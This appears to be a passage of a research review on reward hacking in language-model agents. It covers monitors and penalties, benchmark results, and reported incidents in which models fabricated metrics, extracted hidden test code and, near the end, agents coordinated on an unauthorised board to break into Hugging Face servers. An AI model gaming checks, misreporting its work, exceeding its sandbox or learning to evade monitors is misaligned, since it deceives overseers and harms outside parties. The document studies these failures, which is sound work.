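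| Environment | Monitor | Change in hacking compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Improved probe | −22.4 points |
| Medical | Improved judge | −23.2 points |
| Biography | Improved probe | −9 points |
| Biography | Improved judge | −86.2 points |

Both medical results match those of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. The improved judge also stopped the model from padding biographies with invented facts. In those biographies, 32% of the claims were correct, up from 11% without a monitor but below the 49% achieved by training on a reward that did not favour detail so heavily.

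The improved medical probe flagged 48% of honest answers on the labelled set. Wong and colleagues recommend accepting many false alarms to catch more hacks. This seems reasonable with screening if enough honest answers remain to learn from. They chose some of the thresholds using examples of the hacks, which a developer facing an unknown exploit would not have.

All of these results come from one small model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen models were slow to learn to hack unless asked to look for exploits, and that GPT-OSS models generalised hacking to new coding problems much more readily. A penalty that contains hacking in Qwen3-4B may not be enough for GPT-OSS models.

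### Mistaking honest failure for hacking

An agent's score can exceed its real progress because the agent cheated or because it made mistakes. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) tested whether monitors can distinguish these two causes. The agents used tools, but the study involved no training.

The agent had to reconcile orders with delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders in its list that it had marked complete, so it could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence. Kezendirane labelled each rollout by replaying it to look for these actions, then undoing them in the final state to see whether the score fell. An agent that enters two wrong quantities by mistake may have the same inflated score as one that cheats, but its score does not fall, because there is no manipulation to undo.

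An agent based on Llama 3.1 8B produced 14 rollouts with an exploit attempt and 35 honest failures. The monitors received the full log and a summary of what each action changed.

| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught | Honest failures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, strict definition with a checklist | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, definition by effect on the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
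| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, definition by effect on the score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two deterministic rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Depending on the prompt, the small monitor either flagged most honest failures or missed most exploits. Gemini was much better at telling the two apart, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were only 14 exploits. The rules did best because Kezendirane wrote them for these two types of exploit.

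The rules did not help against an exploit they did not cover. In 25 scripted rollouts, the agent added easy orders from outside the task and completed them, which raised the share of orders marked complete. Gemini usually described this correctly but never flagged it, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. Given only the log, the Llama monitor flagged all 25 exploit rollouts and none of 25 honest failures, but its explanations falsely stated that the agent had removed required orders. When the summary of changes was added, it flagged 15 of the honest failures as well.

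The Llama monitor also raised false alarms on successes as well as failures. In a larger set of rollouts from a different agent, it flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes when given the strict prompt. Nearly all of those failures had a score below the agent's real progress, so an inflated score cannot have caused the alarms. A penalty based on this monitor would fall on a large share of honest rollouts.

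### When most flags are wrong

Even a good monitor produces mostly false flags when hacking is rare. Suppose that 2% of an agent's rollouts are hacks, and that the monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 rollouts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest rollouts | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

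Only 180 of the 670 flags, or about 27%, are correct. If hacking rises to 20% of rollouts, 82% of the same monitor's flags are correct.

Kezendirane's larger set is a more extreme case. Of 288 submitted rollouts, four attempted one of the two known exploits. The Llama monitor with the strict prompt wrongly flagged 116 honest rollouts, so even if it caught all four, only about 3% of those flags were right. (This leaves out nine rollouts in which the agent tried to add outside orders.)

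With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each flagged rollout, the trainer in the 2% example would penalise 490 honest rollouts and 180 hacks. Penalising more honest rollouts than hacks does not by itself remove the incentive to be honest, because a hack loses $0.9\lambda$ on average and an honest rollout only $0.05\lambda$. If the false flags are random, they mainly make the updates noisier.

False flags can still add considerable noise. At least one appears in 56% of groups of 16 honest rollouts. If all 16 rollouts solved the task, penalising a single falsely flagged one determines the whole update. Screening would drop that rollout and leave 15 equal rewards, so the false flag would have no effect.

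False flags do more harm when they are concentrated on one kind of honest behaviour. Suppose 5% of the refund agent's honest rollouts include a second identity check because the customer mistyped a postcode, and the monitor flags exactly those. The false alarm rate is still 5%, but the agent gets the full penalty every time it repeats the check. It would soon learn to refuse the refund after the first failed check. The overall false alarm rate would then fall, which could look like an improvement.

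Penalising honest rollouts can also damage the monitor. In one coding run by Wong and colleagues, the probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start, but hacking never took hold, so essentially all of its flags were false. The model's activations gradually shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. On a separate set of hacks, the share the probe caught fell from 89% to 48%. The outputs looked fine throughout, but the probe would have missed more hacks if any had appeared later.

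### Keeping some signals out of training

The general objection to these penalties is that training against a monitor can teach the model to hide its hacking, and developers cannot then use the same monitor to tell whether the hacking has stopped or is only hidden. In a comment on *a quick list of reward hacking interventions*, a reader guesses that this worry is one reason AI companies hesitate to train against judges, since judges are close to the best oversight they have.

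The usual reply is that developers can train against some signals if they keep others out of training. OpenAI (2026) makes this point in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The same reasoning applies to keeping a ground-truth score out of the reward.

Keeping a second judge out of training may not be enough. When Wong and colleagues trained models against Qwen3 235B as the judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The signal kept out of training should therefore be of a different kind, such as a log of what the program did or human review.

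Developers also need to actively check that a signal stays out of training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a case in which OpenAI accidentally gave the models that assign rewards access to the written reasoning of the models in training, which is one of the signals a developer might most want to keep out of training.

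## When agents using tools in sequence take the shortcut

The monitor experiments mostly trained models that give a single answer. An agent that makes many tool calls has more opportunities to cheat, because it may come across a stray answer file, skip a slow step or edit the program that scores its work. How often it cheats depends on its training, how long and hard the honest work is, and how easy the shortcut is.

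### A benchmark for shortcuts

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark gives an agent a shell, a Python interpreter and 15 minutes for each task. The prompt tells the agent to complete the task and doesn't mention testing or oversight. The tasks belong to four families of six steps each.

| Family | Steps 1 to 4 | Steps 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Clean event logs, validate them, extract features, train a model | Evaluate the model on hidden data, then on corrupted data |
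| Log forensics | Find an anomaly, list the affected requests, collect their data, identify the cause | Write a repair script, then test it on replayed logs |
| Performance optimisation | Time a program, find its slowest part, speed it up, test it on difficult inputs | Run it under a memory limit, then report its speed |
| Multi-file reconstruction | Find missing records, rebuild the dataset, validate it, write patches | Test the result on corrupted data, then write an audit report |

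The agent attempts the steps separately and also in chains of up to seven, where each step needs files from the steps before it. (Thaman does not explain how families of six steps produce chains of seven.) A grader outside the agent's sandbox recomputes the results to decide whether they are correct. Another program applies fixed rules to the log and looks for six kinds of exploit:

- leakage, which means taking the answer from files that are not part of the task
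- tampering with the code or settings that determine the score
- sequence manipulation, which means faking or skipping a required step
- proxy gaming, such as satisfying a weak format check with an almost empty file
- special-casing, which means hard-coding answers to the visible tests
- denial of evaluation, which means crashing or stalling the grader to avoid a low score.

The exploit rate is the share of scored attempts in which this program finds at least one of them.

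In one episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to preprocess data, select features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. R1-Zero opened the script that checks submissions. The script tested whether the report contained three accuracy measures and whether a model file existed, but it never loaded the file. R1-Zero invented three plausible numbers and saved them next to an empty model file. The submission passed the visible checks, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed it.

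R1-Zero's written reasoning described this as prioritising a valid submission because time was short. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification. The agents mostly presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save effort, so a monitor that looks for signs of guilt in the reasoning could easily miss it. (The longer reasoning excerpts in the paper are weaker evidence. The main text calls them verbatim, but the appendix describes them as synthetic reconstructions.)

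### Kind of training

Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025. The last column of the table gives the results on harder versions of the same tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
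| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The five models with the highest rates all learned to reason at length, mainly through reinforcement learning. The most informative comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, which share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9% (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%), against 0.6% for V3 (0.1% to 2.6%), and it was higher in all four task families.

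This is good evidence that the two models behave differently, but it does not show that reinforcement learning is the cause. The example answers may have taught V3 habits that R1-Zero never acquired, such as doing what a user evidently means. The two Claude 4.5 models had a rate of zero on the standard tasks even though they were also trained with reinforcement learning, so the rest of the training probably matters a great deal.

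The samples are also small. The confidence intervals imply about 275 scored attempts per model, so V3's overall rate corresponds to about two exploits. Its rates for the separate families, from 0.4% to 0.8%, would each correspond to less than one exploit, and Thaman does not explain how that is possible. He warns against reading anything into small differences, such as 0.6% versus 0.9%.

The rules that detect exploits can also make mistakes. Thaman checked 50 flagged attempts by hand and disagreed with three of the flags. He found no exploits in 50 unflagged attempts, but with so small a sample, up to about 6% of all unflagged attempts could still contain one. That is higher than the 13 models' average exploit rate of 4.6%.

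#### Training agents in text gridworlds

Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning requires comparing the same model before and after training. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, made this comparison with AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017 that they converted to text. The agent sees a grid of characters and moves up, down, left or right for at most 50 steps. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which training can use, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wants.

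In the Absent Supervisor puzzle, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Crossing it always lowers the hidden reward, but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track and earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn this reward by stepping on and off a single arrow. In Tomato Watering, the agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. Safe Interruptibility tests whether the agent avoids a tile that may shut it down.

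Çağatan and Zhao first tested four larger models without training them. These are some of the averages over 100 episodes:

| Puzzle | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
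| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

In Absent Supervisor, the models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. The results look like reward hacking, but the models were not taking advantage of the supervisor's absence. The prompt templates also contain no objective and no running score, so a model that crosses the forbidden tile may only be heading for what looks like the goal.

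In Boat Race and Safe Interruptibility, hidden reward was higher than observed reward, so the gap between them does not reliably indicate good or bad behaviour. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off one arrow, even though its hidden reward exceeded its observed reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on Safe Interruptibility by accident, because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

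The models may have failed because nobody told them what to do. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, and its observed reward from −19.94 to 6.82. They argue that the missing goal was not the main problem, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached a hidden reward of 48.42 without any instructions. But that compares two different models, and stating the goal closed more than half of the gap in hidden reward between them. The missing goal therefore explains much of the failure in this puzzle. The test covered only one model and one puzzle, and no trained models.

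#### What the training changed

Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. The post-training values in this table are approximate.

| Puzzle | Model | Observed, before | Hidden, before | Observed, after | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7B | −50 | −56 | +25 | +10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14B | −62.5 | −62.5 | +40 | +25 |
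| Boat Race | 7B | −24 | −23 | +22 | 0 |
| Boat Race | 14B | −35 | −29 | +22 | 0 |

(The first row leaves out one of the three seeds, which stalled, and the 14B runs stopped before they had converged.)

Training widened the gap between visible and hidden reward in every row of the table. In Boat Race, all the trained models learned to step on and off an arrow instead of completing laps. But in Absent Supervisor, hidden reward rose by 66 points for the 7B model, more than 87 for the 14B model, and about 50 for the two smaller models, which ended near zero. These gains contradict the paper's claim that training fails to improve hidden performance.

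The agents in Absent Supervisor learned to cross the forbidden tile on the way to the goal, but hidden reward rose, so Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not count these runs as reward hacking.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the shortcut to a lack of exploration. They argue that because a language model can read the grid from the start, it heads for the nearest source of reward and never tries the alternatives. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes similar behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models Çağatan and Zhao trained. In a search task with several peaks, the model often settled on a local peak early and spent most of its remaining attempts near it.

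This explanation fits Boat Race, where Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of 24.07 by completing laps. The trained models earned about as much from a single arrow, so the observed reward did not discourage laps. The explanation fits Absent Supervisor less well. When the supervisor is away, the short path earns more observed reward than the safe one, so training would favour the short path even if the agent had explored both.

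None of the fixes that Çağatan and Zhao tried worked, perhaps because every one left the ranking of the two paths unchanged. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit to individual moves, showing the agent its last ten moves instead of two, and rewarding randomness in its output. They also tried a prompt that encouraged exploration, but it only delayed the switch to the short path.

In another puzzle, Island Navigation, most of the models learned to walk into the water. They lost one point for every move, so they scored higher by drowning quickly than by wandering around without finding the goal. As in the inaction trap, an agent that rarely succeeds learns to limit its losses. One of the 14B runs learned to reach the goal, though.

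### Length of the task

In Thaman's benchmark, exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. The rate jumped to an average of 8.1% at five steps, then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first that the agent cannot check for itself. It can check earlier steps by counting records or validating a file format, but the fifth depends on hidden data or the grader's own measurements. The agent may have less reason to do the work honestly if it cannot tell whether that work has succeeded.

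This is plausible, but longer chains also contain more opportunities to cheat. If an agent exploits each step with probability $e$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one exploit in a chain of $L$ steps is

$$1-(1-e)^L.$$

With $e = 1.7\%$, a chain of five steps has an exploit rate of 8.2% even though the agent is no more likely to cheat on any one step. This would produce a gradual rise, so only the jump needs Thaman's explanation. However, he ran only five chains of each length per model. Across 13 models, 8.1% is about five chains, so a few more or fewer exploits would change the shape of the curve.

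The agents also attempted the fifth and sixth steps as standalone tasks. Comparing exploit rates on these with the rates on steps one to four would separate the effect of chain length from that of hidden checks, but Thaman does not report this comparison. He does report a similar trend in chains of much smaller tasks, such as validating dates or sorting records, where the exploit rate at length five was 2.3%. These tasks appear to have no equivalent of the fifth step, so length probably has some effect of its own.

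Agents can also discover a shortcut in one task and use it again in the next. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a mock file system to text games and planting shortcuts in it, such as a file containing the solution. A program flags an agent as soon as it opens the file, so the test needs no judge. GPT-5-codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten Wordle games, with memory of the earlier games in the same series.

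The models often needed several games to find the file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive". A simpler explanation is that the agent now knows where the file is, so using it again takes very little effort. The series of games that include a first exploit may also come from models that were already more inclined to cheat. Whatever the explanation, testing an agent on one short task would miss exploits that appear only after it has become familiar with its environment.

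### Difficulty of the honest route

The hard versions of Thaman's tasks have up to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits and stricter checks. Agents that solved them without exploits made a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard versions. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The change for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone is too small to be statistically significant, but an increase in all 13 is unlikely to be due to chance. Finding no exploits on easy tasks therefore doesn't mean that there will be none on difficult ones.

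Thaman concludes that agents cheat when the shortcut is simpler than the honest solution. He says both versions of the tasks offer the same shortcuts, but the hard tasks also contain more decoy files, and his file-access rules treat decoys as files the agent should not use. If opening a decoy can count as an exploit, some of the increase in exploits may come from the extra decoys.

Roth and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the planted shortcuts fixed while making the game harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. The rate of hacking rose steadily with difficulty across most of the five models and three games. Each combination had only ten runs, but the results agree with Thaman's, which is encouraging.

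Wong and colleagues also saw less hacking on easier problems, probably because of how GRPO treats rare successes in training. Neither of these benchmarks involves training, so models that have finished training also seem to take shortcuts more often when a task is hard to do honestly.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) complicate this account in *BAITBENCH*, a study of newer agents. They asked seven agents to build models that predict a value from a table of data and to raise their score on a public test set. Each of the three tasks has a shortcut that raises the public score but fails on hidden data.

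| Task | Shortcut | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Rows share a source, such as one customer | Look up that source's earlier values | 82.5% |
| Test rows nearly duplicate training rows | Copy the duplicate's value | 72.5% |
| Labels are random coin flips | Fit the public test labels | 16.3% |

Averaged over the tasks, hacking fell from 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset makes the honest pattern easier to learn, which fits the results on difficulty. But the trend did not hold for the task with shared sources. And if difficulty alone determined the rate, agents should have cheated most in the coin-flip task, where no honest method can beat 50%, but they cheated least there.

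One likely reason is that the shortcut in the coin-flip task was harder to justify. The instructions forbade using the test labels except through the evaluator, whereas the other shortcuts needed only the training data. The judges also counted reading the labels as hacking only if the final solution used them, which lowered the rate.

### Ease of the exploit

Prasad and colleagues found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs across all three tasks, ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.5 often logged no experiments, and its rate was 46.8% in the runs where it did. These rates are far higher than Thaman's, but they don't show that newer models cheat more, because the shortcut in *BAITBENCH* is in data the agent has to use anyway and directly raises the number the agent was asked to raise.

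It is also debatable whether every such run is a hack, because predicting a customer's next value from earlier ones is ordinary practice if the same customers will return. To reduce this ambiguity, half of the runs used a prompt that warned against leaked, duplicated or overlapping data. The share of runs that took the shortcut fell only from 60.2% without the warning to 54.0% with it, and most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4. Runs that took the shortcut despite the warning are much harder to defend as ordinary practice. Two model judges classified the runs and agreed in 93.6% of cases, and a third judge from a different developer gave a similar overall rate.

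How often agents take a shortcut depends on the kind of shortcut, even within one set of games. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on a wider range of games. On average, the models exploited a planted bug in the source code in 34.8% of runs, opened a hidden solution file in 12.7%, and altered an opponent's instructions in 3.8%. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of runs, so a low rate for one kind of exploit does not predict a low rate for another. In a separate test of five models, an explicit ban on hacking reduced it in all five but did not stop it.

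#### Removing the shortcuts

A developer can also make exploits harder to carry out. Thaman calls this hardening and tested four measures, separately and together.

| Measure | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomise file names or add codes that later steps must carry forward | 5.2% |
| Verify that each step took place | 4.4% |
| Remove answer files and restrict file access | 4.1% |
| Protect the grader's files and reject malformed output | 3.8% |
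| All four | 0.8% |

With all four measures, agents solved 82.8% of the tasks, down from 83.2%, which is well within the margin of error. So the agents mostly did not need the shortcuts. For example, after the answer file was removed from the log-forensics task, o3 solved the task honestly. Hardening is a better first step than a penalty because it needs no monitor and doesn't discourage honest attempts.

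The measures overlap, since their separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, more than the original rate of 6.5%. Part of the drop is guaranteed, because an agent cannot read a file that is no longer there. The lower rate shows that the environment is safer, but the agents may be just as inclined to cheat. Thaman does not explain why the original rate is higher than the 4.6% average on the standard tasks.

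He tested only finished models. Training in a hardened environment could be a tougher test, because reinforcement learning would reward any exploit that remained, much as Zhang and colleagues' coding agents earned rewards by copying solutions left on the disk.

### Tools called because of a misleading cue

Training on the final answer can also teach an agent to call a tool for reasons unrelated to the task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, giving it a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They attached a meaningless cue, such as the tag "[REFERENCE]", to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems. The agent could learn to search whenever the cue appeared, whether or not the question required a search.

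They then gave the trained agent new mathematics problems, with and without the cue. The measure is

$$\Delta = \text{search rate with the cue} - \text{search rate without it}.$$

The problems are otherwise identical, so any difference comes from the cue. The two test sets are GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, and DeepMath, which is harder.

| Cue during training | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
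|---|---|---|
| A label imitating a web index | +19.9 points | +39.2 points |
| An instruction to put the answer in tags | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |
| The tag "[REFERENCE]" | +7.7 points | +20.1 points |

An agent trained without any cue showed differences of at most 1.8 points. The pointless searches sometimes coincided with worse answers. For example, accuracy on GSM8K was 81.6% when the answer-tag cue was present and 93.4% when it was absent.

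The extra search earns no reward, so it is not reward hacking in the strict sense, but no reward term discourages it either. A developer who tracks only correct answers could easily overlook it.

When Yang and colleagues attached cues associated with programming to the mathematics problems instead, the agent did not learn to call Python on factual questions. They think this is because accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed almost flat. A cue cannot trigger a successful habit of using a tool if the agent has not learned to use that tool well.

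To test this, they swapped the cues. Programming cues on factual questions increased needless searching by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on mathematics problems had no clear effect on Python use. Apparently, the cue must suit the tool and the agent must have learned the task. But the agent learned only one task in the experiment, so the cause could also be something specific to web search.

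The effect also depends on how strongly the cue is associated with factual questions. With the answer-tag cue, the effect on DeepMath was still 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, but it disappeared at 70%. A developer who has noticed the cue could therefore weaken such a habit by mixing the cue more evenly across tasks. Yang and colleagues used one training run per condition, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

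Their remedy does not require knowing the cue. A model judge decides whether each tool call was necessary, and the reward becomes

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,u,$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the number of unnecessary calls. With this reward, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems that carried a cue, and its accuracy did not suffer.

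But these results cover only mathematics, where the agent should not be searching at all, so an agent that had given up searching would look just as good. The penalty is also large, since a correct answer with two unnecessary calls earns no more than a wrong answer with none. Other agents, such as S1-VL, have stopped using a tool under much milder pressure. Before adopting this remedy, a developer should check whether the agent still searches when it needs to.

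The judge's definition of a necessary call would also be wrong for many agents. It counts a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it, and it explicitly excludes double-checking. A refund agent can often work out the right amount without verifying the customer, so this judge might penalise the identity check that the shop's rules require.

### Tool results that the answer ignores

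An agent may also call the right tool and then ignore what it returns. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "tool-call hacking". The paper studies research agents that answer questions using web search and other sources. These agents are usually trained on one reward for correct format and another for a correct answer. Neither reward depends on whether the agent used the evidence, so it can run a search, ignore the results, and answer from memory or guess.

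Ma and colleagues retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with access to more sources. Afterward, 94.6% of its tool calls were web searches, and only 3.2% opened web pages. They treat this as a sign of tool-call hacking, but an agent that relies on one tool may still read the results carefully.

In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of the search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then moved on to the next step. This is clear evidence that it ignored a result, but they print only one example and say the pattern was consistent without reporting how often it occurred.

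#### Rewarding the use of evidence

Their training method, Proof-of-Use, requires the agent to state after each tool call whether the result was helpful and, if so, which passages it relied on. The reward is the average of three parts, or −1 if the overall format is invalid:

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{change}} + R_{\text{answer}}}{3}.$$

The first part gives +1 for a valid statement and −1 for an invalid one, averaged over the steps. A statement is valid if the cited passages exist and the agent cites something if and only if it called the result helpful. An agent could earn full marks by calling every result unhelpful and citing nothing, so this part does little by itself.

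The second part tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent calls the real result helpful, and $q'$ the probability after the trainer has altered the result. If the agent said yes, the trainer replaces the cited passages with unrelated text, and the reward is $q - q'$. If it said no, the trainer inserts a passage that looks relevant, and the reward is $q' - q$. An agent whose confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.2 when the cited passages are replaced earns 0.7, while an agent whose confidence stays the same earns nothing.

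The last part of the reward covers the final answer. Early in training, it mostly rewards answers that a judge model finds are supported by the cited evidence. As the agent improves, the weight shifts towards correct answers. When Ma and colleagues removed the reward for supported answers, training became unstable and often collapsed.

The method improved accuracy on all the question sets. The table shows the share of answers that a model judge accepted on four of them. The training questions came only from the first two.

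| Question set | DeepResearcher with more sources | Fine-tuned on examples only | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.7% | 45.5% | 67.2% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 67.4% | 41.9% | 78.0% |
| Natural Questions | 58.7% | 56.0% | 67.2% |
| PopQA | 54.5% | 41.4% | 61.2% |

The new agent was also less affected when Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool to a biomedical test. Its score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

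The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the three-part reward, because the new agent first learned from examples written by GPT-5 and DeepResearcher did not. The version trained only on these examples did worse than DeepResearcher, so the examples alone cannot explain the improvement, but they may have made the later reinforcement learning more effective.

A more serious limitation is that the alteration test measures the agent's verdict on the evidence, not its answer. An agent could learn to judge each passage correctly and still answer from memory. The reward for supported answers should discourage this, but it matters less as accuracy rises. Neither accuracy nor more even tool use shows how often the trained agent ignores its tools' results.

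A developer could measure this directly in an agent that takes actions. In the refund example, the developer could replay a rollout up to the identity check, change the result from "match" to "no match" and see whether the agent still pays. An agent that pays in both cases is ignoring the check, even if every call in its log looks correct.

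## Cheating by frontier models in capability tests and on live systems

The benchmarks described so far were built to provoke or measure reward hacking. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's frontier models, its most advanced ones, cheated in two tests meant to measure their capabilities. In the first test, the cheating left the testers without a usable result. In the second, agents broke into another company's servers.

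### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs to do the task. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

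METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts.

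| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The differences come from how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person ten hours. It solves eight legitimately, cheats on six and fails six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if they count as successes. The 50% horizon is therefore below ten hours under the first method and above ten hours under the other two. If the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a difference of this size can move the horizon by many hours.

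How to score a cheating attempt depends on what the model would have done without the shortcut, which nobody observed. Counting every attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting every attempt as a failure is too harsh if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, as o3 did in Thaman's benchmark once the answer file was gone.

Discarding attempts in which the agent cheated probably removes too many hard tasks and makes the model look better, because agents tend to cheat more on harder tasks. In METR's data, it left several informative long tasks with no attempts, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

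METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Even the lowest has an interval that spans a factor of eight, and the other two are far longer than the longest tasks in the test. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, METR believes that the model's software and research skills are not significantly beyond the state of the art. The 270-hour estimate is therefore implausible as a measure of ability.

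Both of METR's examples fit the definition of reward hacking if the test score takes the place of a training reward. METR's own definition is a bit broader, because it also covers a model that solves the problem with a forbidden method. Such a solution breaks the rules but may still demonstrate the skill the test was meant to measure.

METR documents what GPT-5.6 Sol did, but why the model cheated is less certain. In earlier tests, METR (2025) concluded from models' written reasoning that they knew users did not want them to cheat and cheated anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about its test environment, but the 2026 post does not trace the cheating to a particular cause in training. The post notes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats.

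METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it gives no figure. It finds the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI's monitoring caught and reported it. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

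### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, the agent must use a given weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents ran code on dozens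 of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data.

#### What the task rewarded

The instructions allowed the model to exploit only the named weakness and warned that any other approach would fail, but OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct. The refund agent's task reward has the same kind of gap.

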